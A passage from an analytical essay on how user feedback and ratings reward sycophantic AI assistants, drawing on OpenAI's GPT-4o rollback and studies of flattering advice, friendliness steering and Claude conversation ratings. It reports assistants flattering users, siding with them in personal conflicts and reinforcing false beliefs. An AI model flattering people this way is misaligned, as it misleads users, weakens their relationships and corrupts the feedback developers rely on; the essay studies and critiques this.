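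User feedback also failed as a safety check. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response, which it later admitted was the wrong decision. The four-step argument gives us little reason to trust a feeling, but the testers' feeling may have reflected practice, since they were experienced at judging models and knew the company's written standards well.

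Some users recognised the flattery too. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes how people noticed after the release that the model agreed with them on all kinds of things. But they may not have been the people who tapped thumbs-up, and such blatant flattery is easier to spot than a reply that subtly takes the user's side in a quarrel.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its later account, it adds that it will block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even if user tests look good, and that it tries to reward replies for being correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written standards, as well as for being liked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often supplement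 human feedback with training examples based on a written specification or constitution, but human feedback remains central.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering advice affects people who ask about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

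The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that approved or disapproved of the writer's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of approving replies relative to disapproving ones, measured on seven-point scales.

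| | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

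People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated replies more highly when told that a person had written them, but approving replies affected their view of the conflict about equally in both cases.

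Participants in the third experiment had discussed their conflict at length and written down their impressions of the assistant before they rated it, so these ratings weren't especially hasty. But participants didn't know that the researchers had instructed the approving assistant to treat participants' actions as justified. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described this assistant as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. The researchers explained the instruction only after collecting the ratings. Asking for a second rating at that point would have shown whether people still valued the advice once they knew.

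The comparison also exaggerates what flattery does on its own. The other assistant had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it may have made people more apologetic than neutral advice would have. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The two studies measured slightly different things, but this result suggests that the other assistant's disapproval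 may account for part of the effects in the table.

It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise makes the user worse off. Reddit readers had judged the people in the imagined conflicts to be wrong, but nobody had established who was at fault in the real ones. An apology may also benefit the sister more than the user. The case against flattery is simpler when a question has a right answer, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic help misled people trying to solve problems.

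### Choosing the assistant that agrees

Most people in one study preferred a sycophantic assistant even after trying alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

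People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective. Many people may therefore have recognized what each assistant was good for and picked the one that made them feel understood. That could be a sensible choice for someone who wants comfort, but it would be a problem if a developer treated it as a judgment of the advice's quality.

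Asking users a narrower question might help. In another experiment, 391 participants rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and on recognising their strengths (by 0.73). They rated the two almost equally on giving practical advice or new perspective (a difference of 0.07). A developer who asked only whether the reply had taught the user something new would have done little to reward flattery. But participants in a longer trial found the sycophantic conversations more *helpful*, so the question would need careful wording.

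The longer trial followed 1,364 people in four groups for three weeks. In three groups, each person had 12 conversations with one assistant (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and the fourth group had none. Some topics were ones where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations than users of the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives away from the assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being.

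The loss of satisfaction is small, and may come from comparing friends and family with an assistant that never disagrees. But ratings of the conversations wouldn't have revealed it, because people judged the assistant by how the conversation went, and any harm showed up in their dealings with other people.

### A month with a friendlier assistant

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction assumes that people's early ratings differ from their later ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some assistants behaved as if they wanted to be friends, joking, expressing emotions and claiming to have had personal experiences. Others were cold and formal.

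The researchers controlled the model's friendliness with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to its internal calculations to make it friendlier or subtracted to make it colder. They randomly assigned participants to five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (friendliest). This let them measure liking, wanting and well-being separately, following Berridge's distinction between craving and pleasure, which he drew from his work on rats.

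| | Difference between friendly and cold assistants |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | No detectable difference |
| Social health after a month | No detectable difference |

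People rated the friendly assistants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging in the twentieth. They gradually tired of the friendly assistants and came to like the cold ones more. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people like a friendly assistant in the long run. Later ratings would correct most of this error but still favour the friendly assistant, which had no measurable effect on people's emotional health.

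The estimate for emotional health is precise enough that an average effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. For comparison, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. Participants felt slightly more positive after talking to the friendly assistants, by about 2.5 points, which a hedonist should count in the assistants' favour, though this benefit also faded.

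The evidence that people came to want something they no longer liked is weaker. Participants became sadder about conversations ending over the month, and this sadness grew faster with friendly assistants, but most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. People are also sad to lose things that are good for them. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less, but we would expect 25 percent by chance if wanting and liking changed independently and each was as likely to rise as to fall. The comparison between assistants is more informative, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly assistant instead of a cold one.

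People liked a friendliness setting of about 0.5 best and were put off by the highest setting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was as friendly as their assistant at a setting of 0.28, so developers may already be fairly close to the level people like best.

### Rating advice after acting on it

People may be better judges of advice once they have seen its results. Sharma and colleagues used software to search 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common kind of severe case, which involved false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe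 risk of these effects received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Ratings were below average, however, when people had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then complained that it didn't sound like them. People who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, still rated their conversations above average, and most of them showed no regret. These groups were small and included only people who volunteered ratings and mentioned the outcome to Claude, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that later ratings are a better guide to what is good for users if people have discovered what went wrong.

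Flattery can prevent that discovery. Suppose a developer asks the user a week later whether the advice about her sister was good. If she followed it and they are no longer speaking, she might conclude that she should have apologised. But the assistant also persuaded her that the quarrel was her sister's fault, so she may see the silence as further proof that the assistant was right. More time to think wouldn't help much if she was reasoning from the assistant's version of events. She would need to hear from her sister, or from a friend willing to disagree with her.

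This is a more serious problem for step D than careless tapping, because even thoughtful answers can mislead a developer if the assistant has influenced what users believe. Ratings still help catch obvious failures, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a developer has less reason to treat a thumbs-up as a considered judgement when the user likes the reply mainly because it agrees with them.

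None of these experiments settles step B, because none tests whether quick or careful judgements of the same replies better predict how well people's lives go afterwards. Some people who chose the sycophantic assistant after trying all three may have wanted company more than advice, and might have chosen it again after a week's thought. Sharma and colleagues allow that high ratings for such conversations could reflect a robust desire to defer to someone else. Whether that desire is good for a person depends on what she gives up for it, and a month of mood measurements may be too short to show that.
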